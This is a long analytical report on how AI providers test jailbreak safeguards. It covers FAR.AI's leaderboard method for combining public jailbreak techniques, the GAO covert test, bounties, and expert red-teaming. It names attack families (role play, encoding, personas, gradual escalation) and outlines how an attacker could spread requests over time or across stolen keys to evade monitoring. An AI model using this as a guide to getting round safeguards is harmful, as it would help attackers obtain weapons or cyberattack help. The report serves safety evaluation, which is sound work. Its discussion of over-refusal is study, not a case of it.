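The 30-day limit also weakens the monitoring. If an attacker spreads thirty questions evenly over three months, the logs contain only about ten at any time. Anthropic can keep flagged requests for longer, but it may not have flagged the parts of a well-disguised task.

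OpenAI offered a different approach in August, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's rule. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI can act on that signal, but its staff cannot read the conversation unless the customer shares it, for example to appeal a decision.

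OpenAI had not published the technical details of Private Safety Processing when it announced the system. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders could not yet check whether the system could trace patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the content.

Anthropic soon softened its own rule. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that businesses had pushed back. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* presents a system that the company designed with more than 100 businesses. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse. The software sends any flags to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

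Until this system is ready, eligible businesses can use Fable 5 and its successors without retention for their internal work. Anthropic's *Covered Models* keeps 30-day retention as the default for everyone else, including users of Fable 5.2, which was added to the list in November 2026. The classifiers that check individual requests still apply to all customers, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption if someone abuses it.

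A large bank is unlikely to be an attacker, but someone may steal its credentials. Anthropic says it has seen such thefts and that they are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. During the temporary exemption, a thief with a bank's API key would face less monitoring than an ordinary customer. Once the new system is running, the bank's staff should receive a warning, and they may be better able than Anthropic to tell that the activity didn't come from a colleague.

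Both companies say their new systems can detect patterns across accounts, but neither said in its announcement whether this includes different customers' accounts. If it does not, someone with keys stolen from three customers could divide a task among them, leaving only a third of the evidence in each customer's accounts.

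## Testing against non-expert attackers

A provider can test its safeguards against non-expert attackers by collecting the published techniques these attackers copy and running them automatically in bulk. This takes little enough effort that the provider can repeat the test whenever it changes a model or a classifier.

### The procedure

Testers first gather jailbreaks from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Providers often block exact copies of well-known prompts, so the testers work out the technique behind each jailbreak and write it as a template that can hold any request. A program then combines the templates in many ways.

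The testers also need a list of harmful goals, worded the same way for every system. They first send each goal without a jailbreak, to see what someone can get by simply asking, and then send it inside the combined templates. Running thousands of combinations on hundreds of goals is expensive, so they try each combination on a few goals and continue only with those that do well. Later rounds need new goals, since a combination may have succeeded on the first few by chance.

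A grader, usually another language model, decides which answers contain real help, and people check a sample of its decisions. The testers also send harmless requests on the same subjects and count how many the system refuses.

A fixed list of goals becomes less useful over time. Developers can train on it once it is public, and weaker models may learn to do the tasks without help from a hosted model, as Brown and colleagues found with HarmBench.

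### The AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, launched the AI Security Leaderboard, which ranks hosted models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. For the leaderboard, Timm and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources. Twenty-three can carry a request on their own. For example, an attacker could give the newspaper's crossword model a half-finished page of solutions to complete. Another 21 add something to the request, such as a persona or a false claim of authority, and 17 change its form, for instance by encoding the text or turning it into an image. The last six are fixed follow-up messages that ask for more after the model has replied.

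These techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The team drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, built another 500 by hand. The red-teamer chose techniques that tend to work in practice but did not tailor them to any one model. The team left out methods that revise an attack based on the target's answers, because running them on so many goals would have cost too much.

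The test used 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were requests for technical information that is harmful whatever the reason for asking, and two outside specialists reviewed each of these. The other half were less technical but had an obviously harmful purpose. To count as universal, a combination had to succeed on at least 75% of the goals in a domain, or 54 of 72, which required at least 18 successes in each half.

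Asking directly, without a jailbreak, almost never worked. The team sent each goal ten times and counted a success if any answer gave substantial help. Fable 5 helped with none of the 360 goals, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Grok 4.5 with 15.

The jailbreak tests had three rounds. The first tested each combination on eight goals per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least four. This removes most weak combinations using few tests. A combination that works on 20% of goals has about a 6% chance of passing, while one that works on 80% has about a 99% chance. The second round used 24 new goals per domain and again required success on at least half, and the third used all 72.

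| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by hand | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the hand-picked combinations were universal in at least one domain, so an attacker with a little experience would hardly need to search. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share was 46%. The hand-picked combinations did best in the same domains as the random ones, which suggests the red-teamer was exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently.

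The zeros are good evidence that this kind of attack rarely produces a universal jailbreak on those models. If 0.3% of the possible random combinations had been universal on Fable 5, a sample of 1,000 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one. The team also ran the first round for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning, which generally makes a model easier to jailbreak than the high reasoning it used for the other two. The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks either. These results don't cover expert attackers who adapt their techniques to a particular model.

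### Differences between domains

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says $58 is enough to obtain harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. The technical results do not support this, because a jailbreak counted if it was universal in just one domain. The team's more detailed cost estimates include no universal jailbreak for biology on either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

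The providers' filters may explain the difference. The team recorded how often each provider's filters rejected a plain harmful request before the model wrote anything. The table averages the two halves of the goals and compares these rates with the estimated cost of finding a first universal jailbreak.

| Domain | Grok 4.5: requests rejected | Grok 4.5: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: requests rejected | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost |
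|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | Over $14,200 | 99% | Over $14,200 |
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 |

Both companies filter most biology requests before the model sees them, and biology is the only domain in which both models resisted the attacks. The filters may be the reason, but the companies may also have trained the models harder on biology. The chemistry results for Grok 4.5 show that a filter may catch some plain requests yet offer little protection against jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreak for explosives, even though OpenAI's software rejected fewer than one in ten plain explosives requests before they reached the model, so later safeguards must have provided most of the protection.

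The hand-picked combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but the newer model had as many or more in the other four domains. SpaceXAI had evidently made progress on biology, where the harm could be greatest.

### What the cost figures measure

The team calculated the averages of $58 and $278 by dividing what it spent on attacking each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that it spent about $3,700 in total on attacking Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on attacking Gemini 3.1 Pro.

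A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and would stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for someone who tries the combinations one at a time. This attacker tests a combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. He then tests each survivor on up to 103 requests in all to confirm that it meets the 75% bar. The expected cost is

cost = *c* × (8 + 95*s*) × (*N* / *W*) × *R*.

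Here *c* is the average price of one request and *s* is the average chance that a combination survives the first eight, so the part in brackets is the average number of requests per combination. *N* is the number of combinations in the pool and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker has to try about *N* / *W* combinations to find one that does. *R* is 1 if the successful combinations are all different and higher if they are near copies of one another, because ten versions of one trick count as only one weakness.

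The expected cost is about $48 if each request costs 5 cents, 5% of combinations survive the first test, 20 out of 1,000 would pass both, and *R* is 1.5. With the team's data, the median across the five domains is $164 for Grok 4.5 and $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skipped the quick first test would pay $925 for Grok 4.5 and about $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

If the search finds no universal jailbreaks for a model, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. The team instead sets *W* to 3, because if three successes were expected, the chance of seeing none would be e⁻³, or about 5%. This gives a lower bound of about $14,200. Fable 5 in every domain and Grok 4.5 in biology share this bound, so it is of little use for comparing how hard they are to jailbreak. A larger search that also found nothing would raise the bound.

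FAR.AI describes the gap between the models as more than a hundredfold, but this compares $58 from the first method with $14,000 from the second. Using the second method for both gives a gap of at least 87-fold between Grok's median and the lower bound. The ranking does not depend on the choice of method. When the team varied the main settings of its formula, Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

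These prices cover only what the provider charges for using the model. They leave out the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit, which an attacker would have to repeat or obtain from someone else, and any accounts lost to bans. In the first round, the team sent 40,000 requests from the random pool to Grok 4.5, or about 635 for each universal jailbreak the team eventually found. If the provider flagged every request and each flag carried a 2% chance of a ban, as in the earlier example, the attacker would lose about 13 accounts per jailbreak, so monitoring could make a $58 jailbreak considerably more expensive.

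### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the leaderboard together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model does not meet this standard if someone can use known or easily discovered combinations of the 67 techniques to reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

The standard is more useful for identifying weak systems than for certifying strong ones. Two companies already sell models that withstand all the combinations FAR.AI tried, so a competitor can't plausibly claim that such protection is impossible. But a model that passes may still be vulnerable to a technique outside the collection. To meet the standard, FAR.AI mostly recommends layers similar to those already described, including independent filters and probes of the model's activations. It also suggests monitoring the model's hidden reasoning, which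 may reveal that the model is about to comply even if the final answer is encoded.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. Timm and colleagues report no test on harmless requests, so a model that refused every message would meet the standard. The standard would need to include such a test before governments used it for purchasing.

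### Grading the answers

Early jailbreak tests often counted any answer that was not a refusal as a success. By that measure, a jailbreak would succeed if it got the crossword model to say only that 7 across contains some vowels, which doesn't help the attacker. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu, Bowen and colleagues (2024) introduced a grader that gives a refusal no credit and scores other answers by how specific and convincing they are. They found that earlier graders had exaggerated the success of many jailbreaks, which got the model to respond but not to say anything useful.

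The leaderboard uses three automated graders, all based on GPT-5.4-mini. One scores how fully the answer complies, another scores whether it addresses the original goal, and the third scores how many harmful details it contains from a list prepared for that goal. An answer counts only if the first two scores reach 0.75 and the third reaches 0.5. This excludes answers that comply fully with a different request and answers that stay on the subject but give only general information.

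Five members of the team checked the graders on 600 answers. After the team reviewed the disagreements again without seeing the earlier verdicts, the graders matched the human verdicts on 89% of the answers. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes.

The second error matters a great deal when a jailbreak has to reach a fixed bar. If the errors are spread evenly, a technique that really works on a share *q* of the goals will receive an average score of

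0.764*q* + 0.023(1 − *q*).

A technique that works on 90% of the goals would then score only 69% and not qualify as universal. It would have to work on about 98% of them to score the required 75%. The true numbers of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could therefore be well above 63 and 18.

The biology results are the most uncertain, because the graders missed a third of the real successes in that domain. If those errors were spread evenly, even a technique that worked on every biology goal would score only about 67%. The spread can't be quite that even, since ten combinations met the threshold for biology on Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence than it appears.

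This problem is less likely to affect the zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI. The team read 100 randomly chosen answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and 100 from GPT-5.5, and found no real successes that the graders had missed. They did not repeat the check on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. The team members who read them were not specialists in the subjects, and they looked for enough detail for a specialist to assess, so an answer with precise but wrong quantities could count as a success.

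Wrong answers are a real possibility because a jailbreak can make a model less competent. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this loss *The Jailbreak Tax*. It can be expressed as

tax = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without the jailbreak.

The two attacks on Claude Opus 4 described earlier had taxes of 34% and 57%, since they reduced its score on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. The tax on truly harmful tasks is hard to measure because testers would have to find out whether a weapon worked. Nikolić and colleagues instead made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then jailbroke the models.

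A provider should not rely on the tax for protection. Timm and colleagues cite 2026 research indicating that it disappears as models become more capable.

### Counting refused harmless requests

A safeguard can score well on harmful requests by blocking everything on a subject. Fable 5's provider rejected all of the leaderboard's plain harmful requests, in all five domains, before the model wrote anything. Either an accurate classifier or a very broad one could produce this result. The biology classifier was probably very broad, since FAR.AI ran its test before Anthropic reported that it had narrowed that classifier.

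*FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark from the company Scale AI, deals with this by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject. It gives each model one score for harmful help and another for unnecessary refusals, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave relatively little harmful help but refused more harmless requests than any other model tested. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, refused almost no harmless requests but gave more harmful help than any other model.

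A drop in harmful answers is evidence of a better classifier only if refusals of harmless requests have not risen. Suppose testers send each of two systems 100 harmful requests and 100 matched harmless ones. The first system answers ten of the harmful requests and refuses five of the harmless ones, and the second answers two and refuses 60. If the testers report only the results for harmful requests, the second system looks five times safer. But the first system's provider might get the same result without improving its classifier, by lowering the threshold at which it blocks requests.

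Matched requests are deliberately difficult, so the second system would refuse fewer than 60% of its customers' messages in normal use. For example, Anthropic's 2025 classifiers flagged graduate chemistry questions far more often than ordinary traffic. Testers need ordinary traffic to measure how much the average customer will be inconvenienced, and they need matched requests to check whether the system can distinguish legitimate users, such as toxicologists, from poisoners.

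Testers can also put harmless requests through the same encodings and role-play templates as the harmful ones. If the system blocks an encoded soup recipe, it may be reacting to the encoding rather than to harmful content, and it could fail to block a harmful request that uses a less familiar encoding or template.

### The Government Accountability Office's covert test

A scripted test cannot show what happens when a person reads each refusal, rewords the question and keeps going for hours. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tried this kind of persistent questioning in spring 2026 without telling the developers. It published the results on 18 November in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

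The investigators chose Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most-used chatbots. They randomly assigned two chatbots to each of two scenarios, a bombing intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. According to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, they posed as ordinary users. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

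Each of the four chatbots refused at first or otherwise resisted, but the investigators got past the safeguards with common techniques such as role play, encoded text and gradual escalation. They obtained usable plans from each one in less than 12 hours. GAO did not publish the prompts or reveal which chatbot produced which plan.

The investigators checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with specialists. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of computer systems and security, told Cybernews that a bomb squad commander confirmed that a proposed device would detonate. These checks of accuracy were better than the leaderboard's, although the investigators could not safely test every instruction. They found mistakes, including inaccurate maps, but judged the plans "largely viable".

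The companies did little to stop the accounts involved. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or a software error. Account monitoring should detect a pattern like twelve hours of repeated refusals about bombs or substations, but in these four cases it did not prevent the investigators from finishing.

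### How much the covert test proves

The result shows that determined people could get dangerous help from all four chatbots at the time, but with only one attempt per chatbot, it doesn't establish how often they would succeed. Even if attackers had the same chance of success against each chatbot, four successes in four attempts would be reasonably consistent with a success rate as low as 47%, since 0.47⁴ is about 5%.

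The test also provides no basis for ranking the companies, because they faced different scenarios. Anthropic raised both points, and GAO agreed, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. A ranking requires sending every chatbot the same requests, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, did in a test described by ASIS International. Its prompts contained clues that the user had an extremist motive. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time.

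Anthropic's other objection is about uplift, meaning how much the chatbots added to information already on the internet. GAO could not measure this because it had no comparison group that used only a search engine. It agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered it outside the investigation's scope. Without one, the 12 hours are hard to interpret, because a plan that would take a novice three months without a chatbot is much more worrying than one that would take 15 hours.

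MeriTalk reports that the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify which details had come from ChatGPT. GAO pointed to further information in its description of the method and maintained that ChatGPT had supplied information that could be used in an attack.

It is also doubtful that the testers represent non-experts. They used common techniques, and a novice could spend 12 hours on an attack. But they were professional investigators with access to specialists, and they could adjust their approach after every reply. An amateur might have given up earlier or failed to recognise which answers were worth pursuing.

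OpenAI later took the requests that had produced 325 of the responses, sent them to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* adds that OpenAI judged three of the original responses to have violated its policies, and that Astra refused the prompts that had led to them. OpenAI ran this test itself. The test was also a static attack because it only reused old requests, whereas the original investigators would have responded to Astra's refusals by trying something else.

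Three bad responses out of 325 is a failure rate of only about 1%, but GAO still counts the attempt as a success for the attacker. The low rate and the attacker's success are compatible because a person can assemble a plan from many answers that are harmless individually and a few that are not. FedScoop reports a similar disagreement over more than 300 prompts to one unnamed company, which classed about a third of the results as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections to something safer. Walsh replied that the investigators had still obtained what they wanted. For non-expert attackers, testers should report whether the attacker completed the task as well as how many of his messages succeeded.

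Google and SpaceXAI also said they had improved their safeguards since the spring. SpaceXAI added that it moderates paid American accounts, such as those GAO used, less strictly than free or foreign ones because it considers them less risky. An attacker may be able to get the looser moderation by buying a subscription, so a test has to specify the type of account as well as the model.

Claude and ChatGPT failed in GAO's tests but held up on the leaderboard, and these results are compatible because the tests differed. For the leaderboard, Timm and colleagues tested newer models and required a single fixed technique to work on three-quarters of a domain. GAO's investigators needed only one plan and could use a different approach for each part of it. One of their scenarios, a physical attack on the grid, is also outside the leaderboard's domains. A provider that relied on the leaderboard alone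 could miss a patient amateur who succeeds without a universal jailbreak.

In a more informative test, the organisers would recruit people with no jailbreaking experience and randomly give half a chatbot and the other half only a search engine. Both groups would have the same amount of time, and specialists would grade their work without knowing which tool each participant had used. The UK AI Security Institute made this kind of comparison in its study of virus-recovery protocols. The organisers would have to ensure that no participant left with a workable attack plan. They could use harmless tasks instead, but those would not trigger the chatbot's safeguards unless the provider supplied a version trained to refuse them.

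## Testing against expert attackers

To test how well a system withstands people who study it and change approach after every refusal, a provider has to recruit such people and let them attack it. Testing with a fixed set of published techniques cannot measure this. The provider mainly measures **bypass effort**, the time, money or number of attempts an attacker of a stated skill level needs to find a working jailbreak.

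### Setting up the test

The imagined company that sells a research assistant to biology students required that finding a universal jailbreak take an expert at least 40 hours. To test this, it might hire ten people for up to 100 hours each, the time its threat model gives an attacker.

The people who test a model by playing expert attackers need expertise in jailbreaking. A virologist without it would mostly ask plain questions, which the company can have a program ask for much less money. The company still needs biologists to judge the answers.

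A developer also has to decide whether to hire people who have attacked its earlier models. OpenAI did so for the GPT-5.6 family, which includes GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that returning testers already know the company's rules and safeguards, so they don't start from scratch with each model. They probably find more weaknesses per hour than new testers would. However, they may keep to the kinds of attack that worked last time, so a few newcomers are worth including.

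Testers' knowledge of the safeguards can matter as much as their skill. In a black-box test they see only what a customer sees, while in a grey-box test the provider gives them some inside information. OpenAI let its outside testers see each classifier's verdict as they worked and read the reasoning of the model that decides whether to block an answer. A real attacker usually sees only that the system has refused, and has to guess which safeguard was responsible. McKenzie and colleagues' attack on layered safeguards depended on knowing which safeguard had caused a refusal.

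Grey-box testers, who have some inside information about the system, find more weaknesses in the same number of hours than testers with only customer access, which helps a provider that wants to fix them. But a criminal without that information would need a different amount of time, and nobody can reliably estimate it from the grey-box testers' hours. The provider could measure both times by releasing information in stages. Its testers might work as ordinary customers for the first 50 hours and receive the classifier scores for the rest of the test, while the provider records when they find each jailbreak.

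Account bans cause a similar difficulty. If the company bans testers as it would ban customers, they spend their time opening accounts and the company learns less about its classifiers. If it switches bans off, the test leaves out a safeguard that real attackers would face. The company can avoid both problems by letting testers continue and recording when it would have banned them. Suppose a tester sends a flagged request every two minutes and finds a jailbreak after seven hours. If each of his 210 flagged requests carries a 2% chance of a ban, as in the earlier example, he would have lost about four accounts. The company can then report a bypass effort of seven hours and about five accounts, including the one he was using when he succeeded. The staff who review flagged accounts must not know which ones belong to testers, or they will look at them more carefully than usual.

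### Defining success

A tester can nearly always get a model to say something it shouldn't, so the company has to define a successful attack before testing starts. A low bar makes the effort needed to bypass the defenses look small, while a very high one lets the company dismiss a dangerous technique because it failed on a few questions.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with a quick check, then a harder one. Four private testing organisations first looked for techniques that produced prohibited answers to several different requests. OpenAI then tried these techniques on CyberGym and ExploitBench, two collections of hacking tasks that require the model to carry out a long series of actions. The company says serious misuse in computer security takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needed a new jailbreak for every exchange would have to put in rapidly increasing effort,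 and the model would do the work less well.

A long task therefore requires a very reliable jailbreak. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single block ends the session. A jailbreak that works 95% of the time at each step would finish the task only about 0.6% of the time, while one that works 99.5% of the time would finish it about 61% of the time. In a test of ten separate questions, both would usually succeed on at least nine.

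Jailbreaks also vary widely in importance. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds. Minor jailbreaks reach only the probably harmless requests in its safety margin, narrow harmful ones obtain one specific kind of dangerous help, and universal ones open up a whole class of it. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a common scale that the Frontier Model Forum has drafted for jailbreaks in computer security. The scale gives a jailbreak zero to three points each for the capability it adds, the range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak gets three points for capability if the model works about as well as it would without safeguards, and three for range if the jailbreak works on at least two unrelated kinds of attack without being redesigned. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises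 against relying on the scale before then.

### Paying for effort

A provider can pay testers by the hour or offer a bug bounty, which pays only for success. Bounties attract people the provider would never have thought of hiring, and it pays nothing if they fail. But a bounty hunter has to consider how likely he is to be paid. Suppose a provider offers $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Someone with a 10% chance of winning it after 50 hours of work can expect about $52 an hour. If he could earn $200 an hour elsewhere, he would need about a 38% chance to make the bounty worthwhile.

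Better safeguards reduce the chance of winning a bounty, so a bounty of fixed size attracts less effort as the system gets harder to break. If nobody submits a jailbreak, many experts may have tried and failed, or they may have decided that the odds were too low to try. A provider that wants its bounty to count as evidence therefore has to estimate how many hours people spent, and raise the reward as its safeguards improve. It could also pay testers an hourly fee to keep them working through long unsuccessful stretches, plus a large bonus for a universal jailbreak.

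A jailbreak programme's terms matter as well as its pay. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic both run paid programmes for jailbreaks related to CBRN weapons, but researchers have to apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and accept a grade based on criteria they cannot see. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is unpaid, but anyone can take part without a confidentiality agreement and can publish after coordinating the timing with the company. The paid programmes probably miss some capable people who want to publish, and the unpaid one probably misses some who need the income.

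### The UK AI Security Institute's expert tests

The largest public record of expert testing comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which has worked with leading developers to attack their systems before and after release. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

The time this took varied widely. In the comparison described earlier, an expert's time rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The requests in that comparison concerned biological misuse, and the two jailbreaks worked about equally well. Davies gives two further comparisons.

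| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | About 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| The same model, other harms compared with biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours | About 30 |
| Recent models from different providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |

Comparing harms within one model is especially useful because the testers and the underlying model stay the same. Davies attributes the difference between harms to companies' dedicated work on a small group of biological requests. A provider that publishes only its biology result may therefore be describing the one subject in which its model takes hours to jailbreak.

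The 40-fold increase is progress, but the two times measure somewhat different things. The 10 minutes for the earlier system exclude the time someone else spent inventing the public attack that the expert used. For the later system, the expert had to develop a new attack. If someone published that attack, the next person might again need only minutes, until the provider fixed the weakness.

The seven hours also depend on the attackers' skill. The institute's team has years of practice and techniques from other systems, and it expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack. Davies calls time a rough measure and says the team is looking for better ones. The comparison also measures how often the model complied, not whether a novice could use its answers.

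The institute has also measured the weak link between capability and resistance to attack. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition it had run with the security company Gray Swan AI. In a straight-line fit, differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31.

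This figure comes from the average success rate of many competition attacks, so it does not directly measure how long an expert needs to find the best attack. It also cannot separate the effects of capability and defense spending, since companies spend different amounts defending different models.

### GPT-5.6 Sol under weak and strong attack

In 2026 the institute tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol over several rounds, and OpenAI tried to fix the weaknesses after each report. OpenAI's system card, published on 9 July, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for computer security in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, and the jailbroken model appeared to keep its full ability on public hacking benchmarks.

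These results differ greatly from those of FAR.AI's leaderboard, published later, on 29 July, in which 1,500 combinations of common techniques produced no universal jailbreak for the same model. The two results are compatible because the attackers had different advantages. Timm and colleagues used fixed techniques and did not revise them for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute's experts could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the classifiers' verdicts, and could keep revising their attacks. By the time OpenAI launched the model, it had also worked to fix the particular jailbreaks the institute reported.

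The leaderboard result supports the claim that copying tricks from the internet is unlikely to give a novice a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the claim that the model resists experts. The institute's testers had inside information, so the hours they needed do not show how long a criminal would need without it. OpenAI also gives no exact times and does not say whether the testers risked losing their accounts.

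OpenAI says it expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model, and aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them. It is hard to tell from these tests whether it has succeeded without knowing how much time inside information saved the testers. If it saved them a little time, the safeguards would delay an ordinary expert by a day or so, but if it saved them weeks, the safeguards would be much stronger than "within hours" suggests. The staged test described above could show which is true.

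OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks it received, but the institute found others in the next round and expects further testing to uncover more of the same kind. The fixes evidently blocked particular attacks without removing the underlying weaknesses, at least for testers with this much access. The weaknesses may be greater in computer security than in biology. On OpenAI's own difficult test examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases.

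Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote on 3 August that the most recent universal jailbreak of a leading model was used to get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. They do not say whether the institute or someone else found it, so the institute's tests are better evidence of how much effort finding such a jailbreak takes.

OpenAI also ran an automated search for jailbreaks, which used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one Nvidia A100 chip. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks under the best universal jailbreak from this search and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards switched on, the jailbroken model solved 10% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

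The fall from 10% to zero applies only to one attack that OpenAI already knew about, so it does not show that the system was secure. The institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in hours. The machine search used an enormous amount of computing, but it was no substitute for testing by a few skilled people. It is still useful for removing weaknesses that would otherwise take up the experts' time, and OpenAI is continuing it now that customers can use the model.

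### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

Anthropic has tested its Constitutional Classifiers with a bounty for selected participants and a challenge open to the public. Inviting participants gives the company some control over their skill and over confidentiality. A public challenge brings in more people with unfamiliar ideas, but many of them may try for only an hour.

Four people got answers to all eight questions in Anthropic's public challenge. They did not necessarily have a universal jailbreak, since contestants could use a new technique for each question. The result is still serious, because an attacker whose plan requires eight answers could get them the same way.

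Their average of about 50 hours covers only the people who succeeded. If 96 others had each tried for 10 hours and failed, the contestants would have spent 1,160 hours in total, or 290 per success. That figure better measures the effort the whole crowd needs to produce a success, though 50 hours may be closer to what a determined expert needs, because many of the others would have lacked the skill or given up early. A provider therefore also needs to publish the hours spent by those who failed, preferably grouped by experience.

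In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, paid attackers in Anthropic's bounty program found about one serious bypass of the original classifiers for every 53,000 queries. This average may overstate how many queries an expert needs, because a few people may have found most of the bypasses while the others sent thousands of hopeless requests.

A bounty can also miss jailbreaks that people outside it find. This happened with a later version of the classifiers, and Anthropic would have overestimated that version's strength if it had relied on the bounty alone.

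A contest's rules affect what contestants look for. Anthropic's contestants could stop improving an answer once the grader had passed it, but a real attacker may have reason to keep going. A company that wants to know the worst possible outcome should pay contestants more for fuller answers.

### Fable 5 before and after launch

In the month before launching Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It attacked the classifiers internally and then ran an external bounty. In a post on DEV Community, a site for programmers, XOOMAR reports that, according to Anthropic, the bounty ran to more than 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak. XOOMAR also reports that independent testers found no critical bypass.

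On 30 June, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and that it regarded every jailbreak reported so far as minor. Both conclusions concern serious failures, so they are consistent with the narrower bypass that Amazon researchers reported within days of the launch. Anthropic also said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests models, considered the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The announcement does not specify how long the centre spent testing, what access it had or what it counted as success, so readers cannot compare this judgement with the UK institute's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol.

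Kovacs's SecurityWeek article *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt shortly after its launch. Anthropic examined his examples and rejected the claim. According to the article, the company found that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous material.

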